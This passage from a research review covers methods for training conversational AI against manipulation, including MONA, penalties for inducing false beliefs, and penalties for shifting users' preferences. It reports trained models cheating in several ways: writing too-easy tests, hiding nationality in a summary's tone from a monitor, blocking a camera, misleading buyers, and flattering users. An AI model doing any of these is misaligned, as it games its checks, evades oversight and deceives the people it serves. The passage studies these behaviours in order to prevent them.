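times the range of possible rewards in one step. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the limit is 0.05 times that range after 50 steps, but 3.1 times after ten. A purchase reveals its quality quickly. A career change or a year of tutoring would take a much longer simulation, and the result assumes that the simulated outcomes are right.

### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue against using hindsight to train very capable future systems. They worry that such systems could find strategies that earn good outcomes on paper but that people cannot recognise as harmful. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, gives each action the score

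$$r = r^{I} + r^{A}.$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps do not count, but an assistant can still learn to ask a clarifying question if the overseer understands why it would help later.

Suppose an assistant makes a user doubt their own judgement in the first turn, then gets an uncritical rating in the third. A conversation-level reward gives the first reply credit for that rating, while under MONA the reply gets credit only if the overseer approves of it at the time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

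They tested MONA on tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning leads to cheating over several steps:

- Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA earned less reward in training but produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- The model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The data made nationality useful for the decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor did not detect. MONA did not.
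- A simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, but could earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirms from the published data that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and MONA 0.0%.

None of these tasks involves influencing a user over a conversation, so the evidence for that use is indirect.

#### Where the approval comes from

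MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging a reply without seeing its results. In the loan task, the researchers tried calculating the approval by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision. The cheating came back because the summary's tone could influence the frozen model.

CollabLLM, REFUEL and IterPO all train one reply at a time, but they score replies using simulated or recorded outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues expect that approval based on simulations with the AI's own policy would create incentives similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on single replies is therefore not enough to get MONA's protection.

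#### What MONA gives up

If the overseer doesn't see the value of a good strategy, a model trained with MONA cannot learn that strategy from its results. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

Education Dialogue gives some idea of how much reward MONA might give up in conversation. Its single-reply teacher learned from Gemini's predictions of which reply would lead to a better lesson, and these predictions resemble MONA's approval. In comparisons, this teacher usually lost to the teachers trained on whole conversations. But Gemini also judged the comparisons, so the missing reward may include some that MONA is meant to give up.

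Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the box-pushing task with small learned predictors. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ideal overseer. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might close much of the gap.

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and prefer better monitoring instead. They also say that it cannot prevent flattery within a single reply. Liang and colleagues' chatbot likewise made its false claim about a television in a single reply, and an overseer who believed the claim would approve of it. The overseer would discover that the claim was false on learning the television's real specification.

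### Verified outcomes and penalties for influence

Developers can also base rewards on facts that the user's opinion cannot change, such as whether code passes its tests. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) combines a reward for correct answers with one for resisting misleading cues. If a cue points to a wrong answer, the model gets a bonus for answering correctly and an equal penalty for following the cue. If the cue points to the right answer, the model is penalized for answering wrongly but gets no bonus for agreeing. This is meant to keep the model from gaining reward by automatically agreeing or disagreeing with cues.

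Verifying a fact helps only if the fact reflects the user's interest. Meta's sales assistant could verify every purchase and still learn to pressure customers. For advice, emotional support or creative writing, there may be nothing suitable to verify.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead penalise false beliefs. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Let $\phi$ list the true facts about the house as zeros and ones, and let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the probabilities the buyer assigns to those facts before the conversation and after the seller's $n$ messages. A language model estimates these beliefs. The seller's belief misalignment is

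$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. If the house has no garage and two vague messages raise the buyer's belief in one from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is 0.2. This can catch a seller who misleads without stating anything false. Across 60 dialogues, it had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, higher than four other measures.

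The formula has a weakness, though. If the seller creates the same false belief over four messages instead of two, the result falls to 0.1.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| PPO to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper says PPO achieved its 77.6% reduction without a significant sacrifice in performance, but the average task reward fell by about a quarter. Some loss is to be expected if misleading buyers had been an effective way to get them to visit. Imitation removed about half of the misalignment with almost no loss of reward.

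Unlike beliefs about a house, preferences often have no right answer. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) studied systems that can change simulated users' tastes through the content they choose for them. The researchers scored the same recommendations by users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

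| Tastes used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty for shifting tastes |
|---|---|---|
| At the time, after the system's influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users liked what they received only because the system had changed their preferences. An ordinary satisfaction score corresponds to the first row and would favour the system without the penalty.

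*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes similar safeguards for language models, such as measuring whether users lose skills and using the results as training rewards or constraints. The developer still has to decide which changes to penalise. Judging outcomes by a student's original preferences would penalise a tutor for helping the student enjoy mathematics, while judging them by the student's new preferences would reward a chatbot for making the student want nothing but more conversation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences can change, and finds that every one either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.
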